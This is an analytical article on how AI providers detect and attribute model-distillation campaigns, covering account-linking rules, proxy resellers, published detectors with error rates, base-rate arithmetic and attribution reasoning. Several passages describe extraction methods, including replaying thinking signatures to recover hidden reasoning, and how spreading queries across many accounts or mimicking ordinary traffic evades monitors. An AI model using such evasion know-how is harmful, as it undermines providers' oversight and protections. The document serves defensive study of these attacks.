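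In fact, the relay belongs to a proxy reseller. A copier controls accounts A to F, and an unrelated translation company uses G, H and I. The two customers share only the relay's address, but linking accounts by that address has put them in one group. Statisticians call this method single-linkage clustering, and its best-known fault is that it can form long chains of weakly connected members. If the relay serves 20,000 accounts, linking by its address would add all of them to the group.

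A stricter rule joins two accounts only if they share at least two kinds of detail. A, B, C and D share a card and the grading instructions. D, E and F share the relay and the grading instructions. G, H and I share a card and the translation instructions. D and G share only the relay, so the rule does not join them. The rule correctly produces a group of six (A to F), a group of three (G to I) and J on its own.

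Another method gives each link a weight that depends on how many accounts share it:

w = log₁₀(N/n)

N is the provider's total number of accounts, and n is the number that share the detail. With a million accounts, a card that pays for four of them has a weight of 5.4, and instructions that six accounts use have a weight of 5.2. The relay, which 20,000 accounts share, has a weight of 1.7. If the investigator requires a total of at least 5, D and E qualify with 6.9, while D and G fall far short.

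Either rule can fail against a careful copier. If the copier had bought a separate card for D and reworded its grading instructions, D would share only the relay with the other accounts, and the investigator would miss it. A lower threshold would catch D but would also bring back the translation company.

### When a reseller supplies the links

Counting kinds of link works only if the links arise independently, but a reseller can create several kinds at once. It may register all its accounts with the same email service, pay for them from the same source and send their requests through the same relay with the same software. In the example, if the reseller paid for D and G with one card, the two accounts would share a card and an address, and the stricter rule would still join the copier to the translation company.

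Payment, address and sign-up details mostly show who runs the accounts. The templates, the order of the questions and the project names in the prompts are better evidence of who sends the requests. In a proxy network these are different parties, and a single account may carry requests from several customers on the same day. An investigator then has to sort individual requests, because sorting accounts won't separate the customers.

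Anthropic found that some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Treating the accounts as a single campaign would have wrongly attributed those two companies' requests to Alibaba. Resellers also serve customers who aren't collecting training data. The network of fake dating apps that Anthropic exposed in September got its access to Claude largely through Chinese proxy services, and its operators wanted Claude for romantic conversation.

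Linking accounts correctly can also spread an earlier mistake. In another post on OpenAI's forum, *False "Distillation" claim on account with no response*, a customer said OpenAI banned their account for distillation a week after they replaced a key that had run up $100 in unexpected charges. The customer opened a new account, and OpenAI banned that one for "Recidivism". OpenAI correctly linked the two accounts, but if the customer's story is true, the first ban was an error and the second ban repeated it. Such errors could affect many people at once, because OpenAI removes whole networks of accounts together, sometimes tens of thousands in a week, according to 新智元.

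The reported size of a campaign also depends on how many accounts investigators have linked to it. In its June letter, Anthropic put the Alibaba campaign at 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days, or about 640,000 a day. In September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, or about 1.6 million a day. The traffic may have grown, or Anthropic may have linked more accounts to the same operator, but its figures do not separate the two.

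OpenAI was more explicit about the limits of its cluster. The number of suspicious users rose from 4,000 to 15,000 by 28 July, but OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the activity was related, and it connected only a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot. This caution was sensible because OpenAI had grouped the users by how they extracted hidden reasoning, and different people can discover or copy the same method. In August, outside researchers told OpenAI about a similar weakness.

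### Requests from real users

Linking accounts is hardest when the copier doesn't write the prompts. In September, Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and that Xiaomi had replayed its customers' past conversations. All of these prompts came from customers who wanted an answer or from the software those customers were using.

Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 user requests to Claude in ten days and passed off the answers as Kimi's. It spread the requests over 5,380 accounts, so each account sent fewer than six a day on average. The requests had no common template or narrow subject, so they would look much like traffic from a legitimate app built on Claude, which also forwards its users' questions. But a legitimate app would normally use a few accounts in the company's own name. Thousands of accounts with false details are suspicious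 whatever the prompts contain, so payment and sign-up records are more useful here than the text of the prompts.

Moonshot's next step may have made its accounts easier to link. Claude's API returns a "thinking signature" in place of the hidden reasoning. Claude uses this signature to retrieve the reasoning when the conversation continues. Moonshot saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. A provider that records where it issued each signature could notice when one returns in a different session, and so link two accounts that share no card or address. Anthropic does not say whether it used this method. A company that spreads a long conversation over several of its own accounts might also cause a match, but it would have little reason to ask for a transcript of the reasoning.

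DeepSeek searched incoming requests for text showing that the customer was using a coding tool such as OpenCode or Anthropic's own Claude Code, both of which can work with other companies' models. It then relayed some of those customers' requests to Claude Opus. This probably made the traffic harder to recognise, because requests that Claude Code had composed for DeepSeek would reach Anthropic with much the same wording and structure as requests from Anthropic's own customers, unless DeepSeek's relay altered them.

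Xiaomi saved its customers' sessions with its MiMo models and later sent them through Claude to produce training data, rather than using Claude to serve those customers. Most of the traffic began just as a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi had offered the trial partly to collect conversations. Replayed sessions can have an unnatural rhythm because a program, unlike a person, doesn't need time to read an answer before sending the next message. However, many of Xiaomi's saved sessions came from coding agents, which also send most of their requests without a pause.

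The content of forwarded requests can mislead an investigator about who is behind the accounts. One Kimi user, whom Anthropic judged likely affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data on one person from cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek forwarded requests from an IT operator working with data from a Russian defence agency. If investigators had linked accounts by the names, languages and projects in the prompts, they would have found many small groups of unrelated users and missed the company relaying their requests.

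According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had created it to harvest customers' exchanges. But an ordinary reseller might also offer only American models, because people in China can use Chinese models without a reseller and have good reason to pay one for American models. The service's accounts, payments and prompts could look just like any other reseller's, whether or not it kept copies of the answers.

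## How well the detectors work

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have reported how many accounts and prompts they found, but do not appear to have published how often their detectors miss a campaign or flag an innocent customer. The closest figure is Anthropic's estimate of how much its new defences reduce the data that copiers collect, which does not count any customers it wrongly suspected. The published error rates therefore come from academic researchers, who test detectors on public collections of text and images because they can't see the companies' logs.

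Researchers measure a detector's detection rate, which is the share of real copying it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of innocent accounts or traffic it flags by mistake. Most detectors calculate a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold, so a more sensitive setting usually raises both rates. The effect of a false positive rate also depends on the unit being counted. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of accounts flags 10,000 innocent customers in every million, while one that raises a false alarm in 1% of weeks wastes an investigator's time about once every two years.

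### PRADA and SEAT

In *PRADA* (2018), Juuti, Szyller and colleagues built what they believed was the first general method for detecting model extraction and tested it on image classifiers. Attackers at that time often had only a few real images, so they made more by altering those images in steps of a fixed size and sent the altered copies to the model.

For each new image from a customer, PRADA records the distance to the most similar earlier image that the model put in the same class. An ordinary customer's distances roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker's altered copies all lie at much the same distance from their originals, which produces a spike. PRADA measures how well the distances fit a bell curve with the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

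W = (Σᵢ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the average distance, and the aᵢ are fixed weights derived from a bell curve. W is near 1 when the distances closely follow a bell curve and lower when they don't. PRADA starts calculating W after 100 queries and raises an alarm when W falls below a chosen threshold.

On a model that reads handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.96 caught all three attacks tested, after 120, 130 and 5,560 queries, with no false alarms. On a model that reads traffic signs, the threshold that gave no false alarms missed one of four attacks. A stricter threshold caught all four and raised false alarms in only 0.1% of 50-query blocks, but this figure leaves out a test in which a self-driving car photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. The distances between these legitimate photographs are far from a bell curve, and the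 stricter threshold produced many false alarms. A coding agent that sends slightly different versions of one file would probably cause similar false alarms in a detector for a text model.

PRADA also depends on the attacker making artificial queries. According to *D-ADD* (2025), it works well against such attacks but is insensitive to others such as KnockoffNets, which copies a model by sending it existing images from another dataset. Copying a language model is more like KnockoffNets, because the prompts are mostly ordinary questions and exercises.

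Zhang, Chen and Wagner published SEAT in 2021. It replaces PRADA's fixed measure of distance with a learned one, a "similarity encoder" that, as *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) explains, its developers trained on adversarial examples to recognise extraction queries. The encoder turns each query into a list of numbers, and two queries count as similar if their numbers are close. SEAT then looks for accounts that send too many similar pairs. One way to write the statistic for an account with n queries is

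s = (number of similar pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

where the denominator is the number of all possible pairs. On 13 sets of image queries, SEAT wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05% of innocent accounts. Attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts, which might have stopped a lone researcher but is little protection against resellers that open accounts by the thousand.

Neither method works on text without modification. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested both on text prompts. PRADA raised an alarm on 49.0% of attackers' query streams and 51.6% of innocent ones, which is no better than chance. SEAT flagged 15.0% of attackers and 14.3% of innocent users. The likely reason is that similarity between text prompts is a poor sign of copying. An ordinary customer may send many similar prompts from one template, while a developer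 assembling a training set usually removes near-duplicates because they add little to the student model's training.

Both methods also test one account at a time, on the assumption that an attacker's account contains a complete attack, so they can miss a campaign that is spread over many accounts or mixed with ordinary requests. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker with enough accounts could evade PRADA. *FDINet* (2023) provided a basis for comparing accounts. It reported that queries generated by the same extraction method differ from a model's training data in similar ways, so two accounts with matching differences may be working together.

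### Comparing a block of traffic with ordinary traffic

The detector that Liu and colleagues published in June 2026 tests whether a window of 1,500 prompts, from one account or many, has the same mix of content as ordinary traffic. It does not assess prompts or accounts individually.

A small language model first converts every prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings receive similar numbers. The detector then compares the window with a sample of ordinary prompts by a standard statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

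MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two different prompts from the window, y and y′ are two different ordinary prompts, and k is a similarity score between 0 and 1. If both sets have the same mix of content, prompts are on average as similar to the other set as to their own, and MMD² is about 0. Suppose the window contains only mathematics problems. If their average similarity is 0.6 to each other and 0.2 to ordinary prompts, and ordinary prompts have an average similarity of 0.3 to each other, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.5.

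To set the threshold, the detector compares samples of ordinary traffic with each other 1,000 times and takes the value that 95% of the results stay below, so a provider needs no examples of copying. Liu and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 0.3%, lower than the 5% or so that this rule might be expected to give. The difference probably arises because the detector compares each new window with 20 samples and averages the results, which makes its score steadier than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. When it compared each window with only one sample, the false positive rate was 5.3%.

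The researchers tested the detector on 14 pairings of extraction prompts with ordinary prompts. One paired medical questions with medical ChatGPT conversations, and another used reading-comprehension questions with and without an extraction template. In the other 12, the extraction prompts came from Wikipedia text and the ordinary ones from collections such as film reviews and news articles. Some windows contained only extraction prompts, as if from a single attacker's account. In others, extraction prompts made up 5, 10, 25 or 50% of the window, as in traffic pooled from many customers.

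Liu and colleagues also adapted six older methods, including PRADA and SEAT, to work on the same windows. Mahalanobis distance measures how far prompts lie from the average ordinary prompt. DATE is a language model trained to detect unusual text. Pseudo-class energy measures how well prompts fit the clusters that ordinary prompts form, and CAP measures how much of the range of possible topics the prompts cover. The columns after the false positive rate show detection rates for different shares of extraction prompts.

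| Method | False positives | 5% extraction | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Pseudo-class energy | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| SEAT (adapted) | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 99.3% |
| CAP | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 95.4% |
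| PRADA (adapted) | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

MMD has by far the lowest false positive rate. Only Mahalanobis distance finds more of the windows with 5% extraction prompts, but it also flags one in seven windows that contain none. MMD's detection rate at the 5% share averages 59% but varies widely. It caught every window that contained the extraction template but only 4% of windows in two of the pairings with Wikipedia text, where the extraction prompts closely resembled the ordinary ones. On five of the pairings, increasing the window size from 100 prompts to 1,500 raised detection at the 5% share from 1.2% to 74.4%.

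These results are good, but the test was easier than a provider's real task. The ordinary prompts used to set the threshold came from the same collection as those used to test it, so normal traffic did not shift between calibration and testing. Most pairings also concerned tasks such as classifying film reviews, where normal prompts vary much less than they do for a general chatbot. For a provider that receives 150 million prompts a day, or 100,000 windows, a false positive rate of 0.3% would produce 300 false alarms a day, and each would point to 1,500 prompts without identifying the responsible account.

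*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested the detector on real conversations over many weeks, and it did much worse. The threshold was set to allow a 1% false alarm rate, but the detector raised false alarms in 11.6% of tests without a campaign. It is sensitive to any change in the mix of content, so it also reacts to week-to-week changes in what people ask a chatbot.

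### Finding accounts that act together

Khilar, an independent researcher, studied the case where payment and network data no longer link an attacker's accounts, so the provider has only the prompts. The provider watches A accounts for a week. The attacker controls K of them, and the provider knows neither K nor which accounts they are. Each of the attacker's accounts sends about as many prompts as a typical customer. The detector should raise an alarm in at most 1% of weeks without a campaign and produce a short list of accounts for review.

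The main obstacle is that innocent users also act alike. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's scripts send one template from several accounts. Khilar calls this benign coordination. Suppose a detector gives every group of accounts a score ψ for how unusual the group's prompts are. The highest score among innocent groups varies from week to week, and the barrier B is the level that it stays below in 99% of weeks. The detector catches a campaign with the score ψ_c only if

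ψ_c > B

Khilar admits that this is close to a definition. It is useful in practice because a provider can measure B on its own traffic without having seen a campaign.

A short theorem limits how often a detector can catch a campaign that looks exactly like some innocent group. If the innocent group appears in a fraction π of weeks and the detector's false positive rate is at most α, the probability of catching the campaign is at most α/π. For example, if π = 10% and α = 1%, then in 1,000 weeks the innocent group appears 100 times and the detector may raise at most 10 false alarms. Even if all 10 concern this group, the detector flags it only one time in ten, and it can't flag a campaign that looks the same any more often. Better analysis of the same data can't raise this limit, so the provider would need some other feature that differs between the campaign and the innocent group.

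A campaign that only partly resembles ordinary traffic gains time. If D measures the statistical difference between a week with the campaign and a week without it, the best possible test needs on average about

ln(1/α) / D

weeks to detect it. With α = 1%, the numerator is 4.6, so D = 1.5 means about three weeks and D = 0.75 about six. Khilar also calculated how many useful prompts could escape an ideal monitor that already knew which accounts to watch. If ordinary users devote a share p of their prompts to the skill that the copier wants, a campaign of n prompts can contain about pn such prompts without looking unusual, plus roughly

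√(2p(1 − p) · n · ln(1/α))

more. In Khilar's data, p was 1.48% for mathematics. A campaign of 1,640 prompts a week for twelve weeks could therefore include about 290 mathematics prompts at the ordinary rate and only 51 extra. Real monitors do not know which accounts to watch, so real copiers have far more room than this.

Khilar's most reliable detector works on the relations between accounts. It summarises each account's prompts in a vector y, which records how the account's topics differ from the previous four weeks of ordinary traffic. For every two accounts a and b it then calculates

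R_ab = (y_a · y_b) / (‖y_a‖ ‖y_b‖)

which is 1 if the two accounts differ from ordinary traffic in the same direction and about 0 if their differences are unrelated. The size of the difference does not matter. An account that sends half mathematics and half everyday questions differs less from the average than one that sends only mathematics, but it differs in the same direction. The detector picks out the accounts that agree most strongly and gives them a score, which is high if they concentrate on a topic without sending near-copies of the same prompt. It then compares this score with the scores of groups from past weeks.

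The detector's alarm threshold has to be set using whole past weeks, because a real week contains groups of related accounts, such as students working on the same homework or accounts running the same company script. Drawing accounts at random from different periods to build an artificial "ordinary" week, a common shortcut in statistics, breaks up these groups. The resulting threshold is too low, so the detector raises an alarm whenever students have a deadline.

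Khilar used WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each internet address as one account. Khilar developed the detectors on about a million messages from April 2023 to April 2024, then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks. The simulated campaigns used 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 prompts a week, or about 33 each. On the earlier data, methods that judge one account at a time had caught such campaigns in at most 1% of weeks. The table gives the new detector's results for the 17 later weeks.

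| What the accounts sent | Alarms |
|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic only | 1.9% |
| Campaign: a mathematics training set | 100% |
| Campaign: the same, mixed half and half with ordinary prompts | 57% |
| Campaign: the closest imitation of ordinary traffic | 4% |
| Campaign: real users' prompts chosen at random | 0% |
| Innocent: a mathematics benchmark run from ten accounts | 100% |
| Innocent: a mathematics benchmark run from three accounts | 34% |

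The new detector is an advance in detecting mixed campaigns. It caught 96% of them in these weeks when it monitored all of a week's accounts together, while Khilar's two other leading detectors caught none. Its false positive rate is uncertain because accounts in the same week share the same events, so 17 weeks amount to only 17 independent tests. Two or three of those weeks contained a false alarm. On the earlier data, the detector raised no false alarms in 24 weeks, but that result is still consistent with a true rate as high as 12%.

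The ten innocent accounts in the table sent a standard set of school mathematics questions, as a customer might do to compare models, and the method flagged them as reliably as it flagged the copiers. Khilar concluded that the method detects a coordinated shift of topic, whatever the reason for it, although the score was designed to recognise machine-generated training data. An earlier version caught only 79% of campaigns with generated questions, compared with 94% of those with questions written by people. Khilar recorded predictions before each experiment and published all 184, including the 74 that failed.

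### Where monitoring of prompts stops working

The copiers' accounts made up between 14 and 50% of all accounts in these tests. A real campaign's share is far smaller. For example, 3,500 accounts among a million customers would be 0.35%. When Khilar reduced the copiers' share to 2.5% or less, no detector caught enough of them to be useful at an acceptable false positive rate.

Among 10,000 accounts, an earlier version of the detector still scored the 50 copiers above the threshold when Khilar specified which accounts to score. When that version had to search for the group, it chose other groups, because a large population contains many innocent users with strong common interests. Links from payment and network data can help by providing a starting point. When Khilar supplied 30% of a campaign's accounts, a search for accounts with similar deviations recovered 96 to 100% of the campaign in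 populations of up to 10,000. The search used the number of accounts in the campaign, which investigators normally don't know, but the result suggests that prompts are more useful for extending a cluster than for discovering one.

Both 2026 detectors also rely on past traffic to learn what is ordinary, and a provider can't be sure that this traffic contains no copying. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding extraction prompts to the reference traffic. When these made up 1% of it, the detection rate for windows with 5% extraction prompts fell from 60% to 31%. When they made up 5%, the detector flagged 63% of windows with no extraction prompts, because traffic without copying had become unusual. Khilar found that a campaign already growing during the calibration weeks reduced the new detector's success rate from 98% to 32%. This is a realistic danger, since Anthropic attributed traffic spanning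 three months to Alibaba alone. Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of older reference traffic and checking whether the thresholds drift.

Forwarded requests may be undetectable from prompts alone. If the customer requests that Moonshot passed to Claude had the same statistical pattern as other users' prompts, the α/π limit applies. Khilar did not simulate this case. Forwarded traffic could still be detectable if one account carried pieces of many people's conversations in an unnatural order.

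Avoiding detection can also make copying less effective. Khilar trained a small model that could initially solve 3.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. After 3,000 prompts from an easily detected campaign, its score rose by 10.4 percentage points. The best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4 points. When Liu and colleagues chose extraction prompts to resemble ordinary traffic, the copy's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%, and their detector still caught every window with at least 10% extraction prompts.

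A large AI company would not necessarily see the 4.4-point loss that Khilar found. That loss is about 18 problems out of 400, and the answers came from existing datasets instead of a live teacher. Another small model, which already had most of the skill, gained 9.8 points from just 100 prompts, and mixing in ordinary prompts caused no measurable loss. The laboratories that Anthropic accuses already have capable models, which may also need few examples to learn some of what the laboratories want from Claude.

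According to Khilar, query monitoring can catch careless campaigns but can only make careful ones slower or less productive. A provider can also run an experiment, slowing down a suspicious group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. In Khilar's simulations, this test detected every campaign that moved its work, but it also gave a positive result in 82 to 98% of trials with an innocent team that had a backup arrangement.

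### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a detector with low error rates can flag mostly innocent accounts if copiers are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 accounts take part in copying. A detector that catches 95% of them flags 950 copiers. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 innocent accounts, it adds 9,990 false alarms. Only about 9% of the 10,940 flagged accounts would then belong to copiers.

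In general, if c is the share of accounts that copy, t the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of correct flags is

tc / (tc + f(1 − c))

| False positive rate | Copiers flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90% |

When copiers are rare, a detector's false positive rate matters far more than its detection rate. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier. If a detector caught every copier but also flagged 1% of legitimate accounts, only 9% of the accounts it flagged would belong to copiers. If it caught only half the copiers but flagged just 0.01% of legitimate accounts, that share would rise to 83%. A company that wants to ban accounts automatically therefore has good reason to miss many copiers in order to ban fewer legitimate users.

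Showing that a detector is this accurate takes a lot of data. If a test on n independent innocent accounts produces no false alarms, we can be 95% confident only that the true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. To demonstrate a rate of 0.01%, a company would need about 30,000 accounts that it knew to be innocent. Juuti and colleagues simulated 30 innocent customers. The 2026 papers used more data, but they measured false alarms per window of traffic or per week, so the formula for accounts can't be applied directly to their percentages. Khilar does convert one result into a number of accounts. A variant of the detector that examines up to 20 groups at once would flag about 160 innocent accounts a week in a population of 100,000. If that population contained 100 copiers and the detector found them all, which no test has shown it could do, only 38% of its flags would be correct.

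The calculation is a strong reason for companies to judge clusters of accounts. Suppose investigators first use payment and network records to narrow the million accounts to 10,000 that came through suspicious resellers, and that all 1,000 copiers are among them. The same detector, with the same 1% false positive rate, now wrongly flags only 90 accounts, and 91% of its flags are correct, because copiers now make up a tenth of the accounts it examines.

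A cluster also lets investigators combine weak evidence. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts, and these errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least five accounts in an innocent cluster of 20 is less than one in 700,000. But benign coordination often makes these errors correlated. Twenty students with the same homework, or twenty accounts that run one company's tests, will tend to set off the detector together, so five flags in such a cluster may be little more informative than one.

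Human review is the other common remedy, and both 2026 papers recommend it. It is practical only if the detector flags few innocent accounts. At 15 minutes per account, one person would need about 68 working weeks to review 10,940 flagged accounts, but less than seven to review the 1,050 flagged at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they confirmed 90% of the copiers and cleared 95% of the innocent customers among the 10,940 accounts, they would ban 855 copiers and about 500 innocent customers, so more than a third of the bans would still be wrong.

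Review helps most when the reviewer has evidence the detector did not use, such as payment records, the company's website or an answer from the customer. A reviewer who sees only the same prompts as the detector may also flag ten accounts for working through the same mathematics questions.

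## How a campaign is traced to an organisation

An accusation such as "Moonshot distilled our model" combines three claims: that a group of accounts acted together to copy the model, that particular people ran the accounts, and that an organisation directed those people. News coverage often treats evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all three. A provider can usually show from its own logs that the accounts acted together. It is much harder to show that an organisation directed the work, because the provider can't see the meetings and messages in which people made that decision.

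### Coordination, operators and direction

Security researchers have long treated attribution as several separate questions. In 2016 Herbert Lin of Stanford University distinguished between the machine an attack comes from, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible. In a copying campaign, the corresponding questions are whether the activity is coordinated, who operates it and who directs it.

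To show coordination, investigators need evidence of behaviour that unrelated accounts would rarely share. OpenAI used such evidence to connect two clusters of accounts, which it calls "Tech and Tariffs" and "ChatGPT compromise", in an influence operation. One user in the "Tech and Tariffs" cluster had ChatGPT write a post that accused American spy agencies of breaking into mobile phone networks, and accounts from the other cluster reposted it on the social network X. Accounts from both clusters also quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of each other. OpenAI checked all the accounts that had quoted it and found that they all appeared to be fake, with few or no followers, and were created in late 2025. It concluded that they were likely all part of one operation. This is good evidence of coordination, but it does not identify the people who ran the accounts.

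To identify operators, investigators need something that belongs to a person, such as a work email address, a login name or a payment card in that person's name. They also have to consider whether someone else could have used it, since thieves use other people's cards and keys.

It is harder to show that a company directed the copying, because employing the person who did it isn't proof. A researcher may copy a model at work to save time, against the employer's rules or without being asked. Evidence of direction would include a manager's instructions, payment from the company's budget, or work that requires systems only the company controls. A company can also benefit from copying it didn't direct, for example by buying a dataset without asking where it came from.

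Doubt about each claim adds to the doubt about the whole accusation. Suppose investigators think it 95% probable that the accounts act together, 90% probable that the suspected people run them if the first claim is true, and 80% probable that those people's employer directed the work if the first two are true. The probability that all three claims are true is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 68%. A reader who sees only one overall confidence level can't tell which claim is most doubtful.

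### What "high confidence" means

Anthropic attributed each of the campaigns it disclosed in February 2026 to a specific laboratory "with high confidence", but it did not define the phrase. US intelligence analysts use it to describe the quality of the evidence behind a judgement. High confidence generally means that the judgement rests on good information from several sources. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but not good enough, or not corroborated enough, for a higher level. Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary or that analysts doubt its source.

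A judgement made with high confidence can still be wrong, as when US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence in October 2002 that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Agencies that share their evidence can also differ in how confident they are. In January 2017, the CIA and FBI had high confidence that Russia's government had tried to improve Donald Trump's chances of election, while the NSA had moderate confidence.

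Intelligence analysts express probability separately from confidence. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times, for example, can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. Under a 2015 directive from the US Director of National Intelligence, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80% and "almost certain" means 95 to 99%. The directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

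AI companies do not have to follow this directive, so their "high confidence" may mean very good evidence, a high probability or both. The phrase may also apply to some parts of an accusation more than others. Anthropic used it when attributing each campaign to a laboratory, but that attribution could mean that the laboratory's staff ran the accounts or that its management had approved the campaign.

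In their joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI state without qualification that six Chinese companies extracted material from American models, and add that they did so "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies were evidently less sure about the government than about the companies. They also claimed only awareness, which doesn't imply that the government ordered the extraction.

"Consistent with" is weaker than any of these phrases, because it means only that the evidence doesn't contradict an explanation. OpenAI called the activity it found in July "consistent with adversarial distillation". Anthropic called its attribution of GTG-20006, a hacking group that targeted Ukrainian and European governments, consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage actor. Anthropic also had other evidence, including a Russian-speaking operator's online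 name and a list of targets that would interest the Russian state.

### Comparing rival explanations

An investigator who starts with a suspect will usually find evidence that fits. CIA veteran Richards Heuer recommended that analysts first list all the reasonable explanations, then look mainly for evidence that contradicts each one. Five explanations are worth considering when a Chinese laboratory's name turns up in a copying campaign.

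| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory ran the campaign | Several employees take part, and the work concerns the company's unreleased models | The operators share nothing except a reseller |
| An employee acted alone | One person's details, private payment, modest volume | Work that needs colleagues, a large budget or the company's own systems |
| A reseller collected the answers to sell them | The answers come from many customers' requests and later appear in data offered for sale | Prompts written for one developer's training system |
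| Another customer of the reseller was copying | The laboratory's details appear only in unrelated requests from the same accounts | The laboratory's details appear in the copying requests themselves |
| Someone planted the trail | All the identifying details are public | Details that only insiders would know |

Heavy traffic from Chinese proxy accounts, aimed at Claude's coding skills, fits every row and therefore can't help an investigator choose between them. Bayes' rule gives the value of a piece of evidence E for comparing two explanations, H₁ and H₂:

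P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)

The last fraction shows how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Suppose that some copying requests carry a label with the internal name of a laboratory's unreleased model. Investigators estimate that such a label would appear in 10% of campaigns run by a laboratory, since most laboratories would remove it, in 5% of campaigns by an employee acting alone, and in 0.01% of campaigns by an unrelated customer of the same reseller. If the three explanations were equally probable before, their probabilities are now about 67%, 33% and less than 0.1%. The label almost rules out the unrelated customer but leaves a one-in-three chance that the employee acted alone. Evidence can therefore be very useful for identifying who operated a campaign but still be weak evidence that the laboratory directed it.

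Planted evidence has misled investigators before. In February 2018, malware disrupted computer systems at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. One part of the malware file, a record of the software used to build it, matched the tools of a North Korean group. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky then found that this record did not fit the rest of the code and that someone had copied it in. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

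A laboratory that was copying Claude could frame a competitor by adding the competitor's project names to its requests. This would take almost no extra effort, because the laboratory would already be sending millions of requests for its own use. No company has published evidence that this has happened. The possibility matters mainly when the whole case against an organisation depends on details that anyone could look up.

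Investigators could once also rule out suspects who lacked the necessary skill. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable sign of who is behind a hacking operation, because AI lets one person do what used to require a team. The same is probably true of copying models. A single researcher with a coding agent can build software that rotates through hundreds of accounts and stores the model's answers, so a well-built system no longer rules out an employee acting alone.

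### Anthropic's three cases of February 2026

Anthropic said it had attributed the campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by comparing IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases with help from industry partners. It published its conclusions but none of the underlying records.

Proxy resellers exist to hide their customers, and some intermediaries automatically obscure user metadata, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI. Metadata may still identify a customer, because a relay that replaces the account and network address may pass on the body of a request unchanged. A coding agent, for example, often includes the path of its working folder, which may contain the user's login name. A developer's own program may attach a staff number or project name to track costs. Anthropic did not say what kind of detail it found.

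Anthropic counted over 150,000 exchanges in the campaign it attributed to DeepSeek. The campaign targeted reasoning across many kinds of task, rubric-based grading, and harmless versions of politically sensitive queries. Identical patterns, shared payment methods and synchronised traffic are evidence of coordination, but a reseller can also produce all of these signs.

Anthropic used request metadata to trace the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. If the tracing was correct, an unrelated customer of the same reseller did not run the accounts. A lone employee is also less likely, because more than one researcher was involved. It is still conceivable that someone planted the metadata to implicate DeepSeek, but less so if it contained details that were not public.

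The evidence that DeepSeek's management directed the campaign is weaker, partly because the campaign was small. At an assumed five cents per exchange, 150,000 exchanges would cost $7,500, which a few researchers could spend without asking a senior manager. The grading requests make it more plausible that the work was official, because a researcher who wants scores for reinforcement learning presumably has a model to train and the computers to train it on. Management may have ordered the work, but the published evidence would look much the same if a small team had decided on it alone.

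**Moonshot AI.** The operators of this campaign used hundreds of fraudulent accounts for over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. They targeted skills from coding to image interpretation, and later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic says it traced the campaign to Moonshot by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

A match between a name in the traffic and an employee's public profile is evidence about who operated the campaign, and its strength depends on what matched. A rare username that someone also uses on a public programming site is much stronger evidence than a common name. An investigator who makes enough comparisons will find some matches by chance. For example, checking 1,000 names from a reseller's traffic against the profiles of 200 employees takes 200,000 comparisons. If unrelated people match once in 100,000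 comparisons, about two matches would be false. Several matches among requests for the same narrow skills would be hard to explain by chance.

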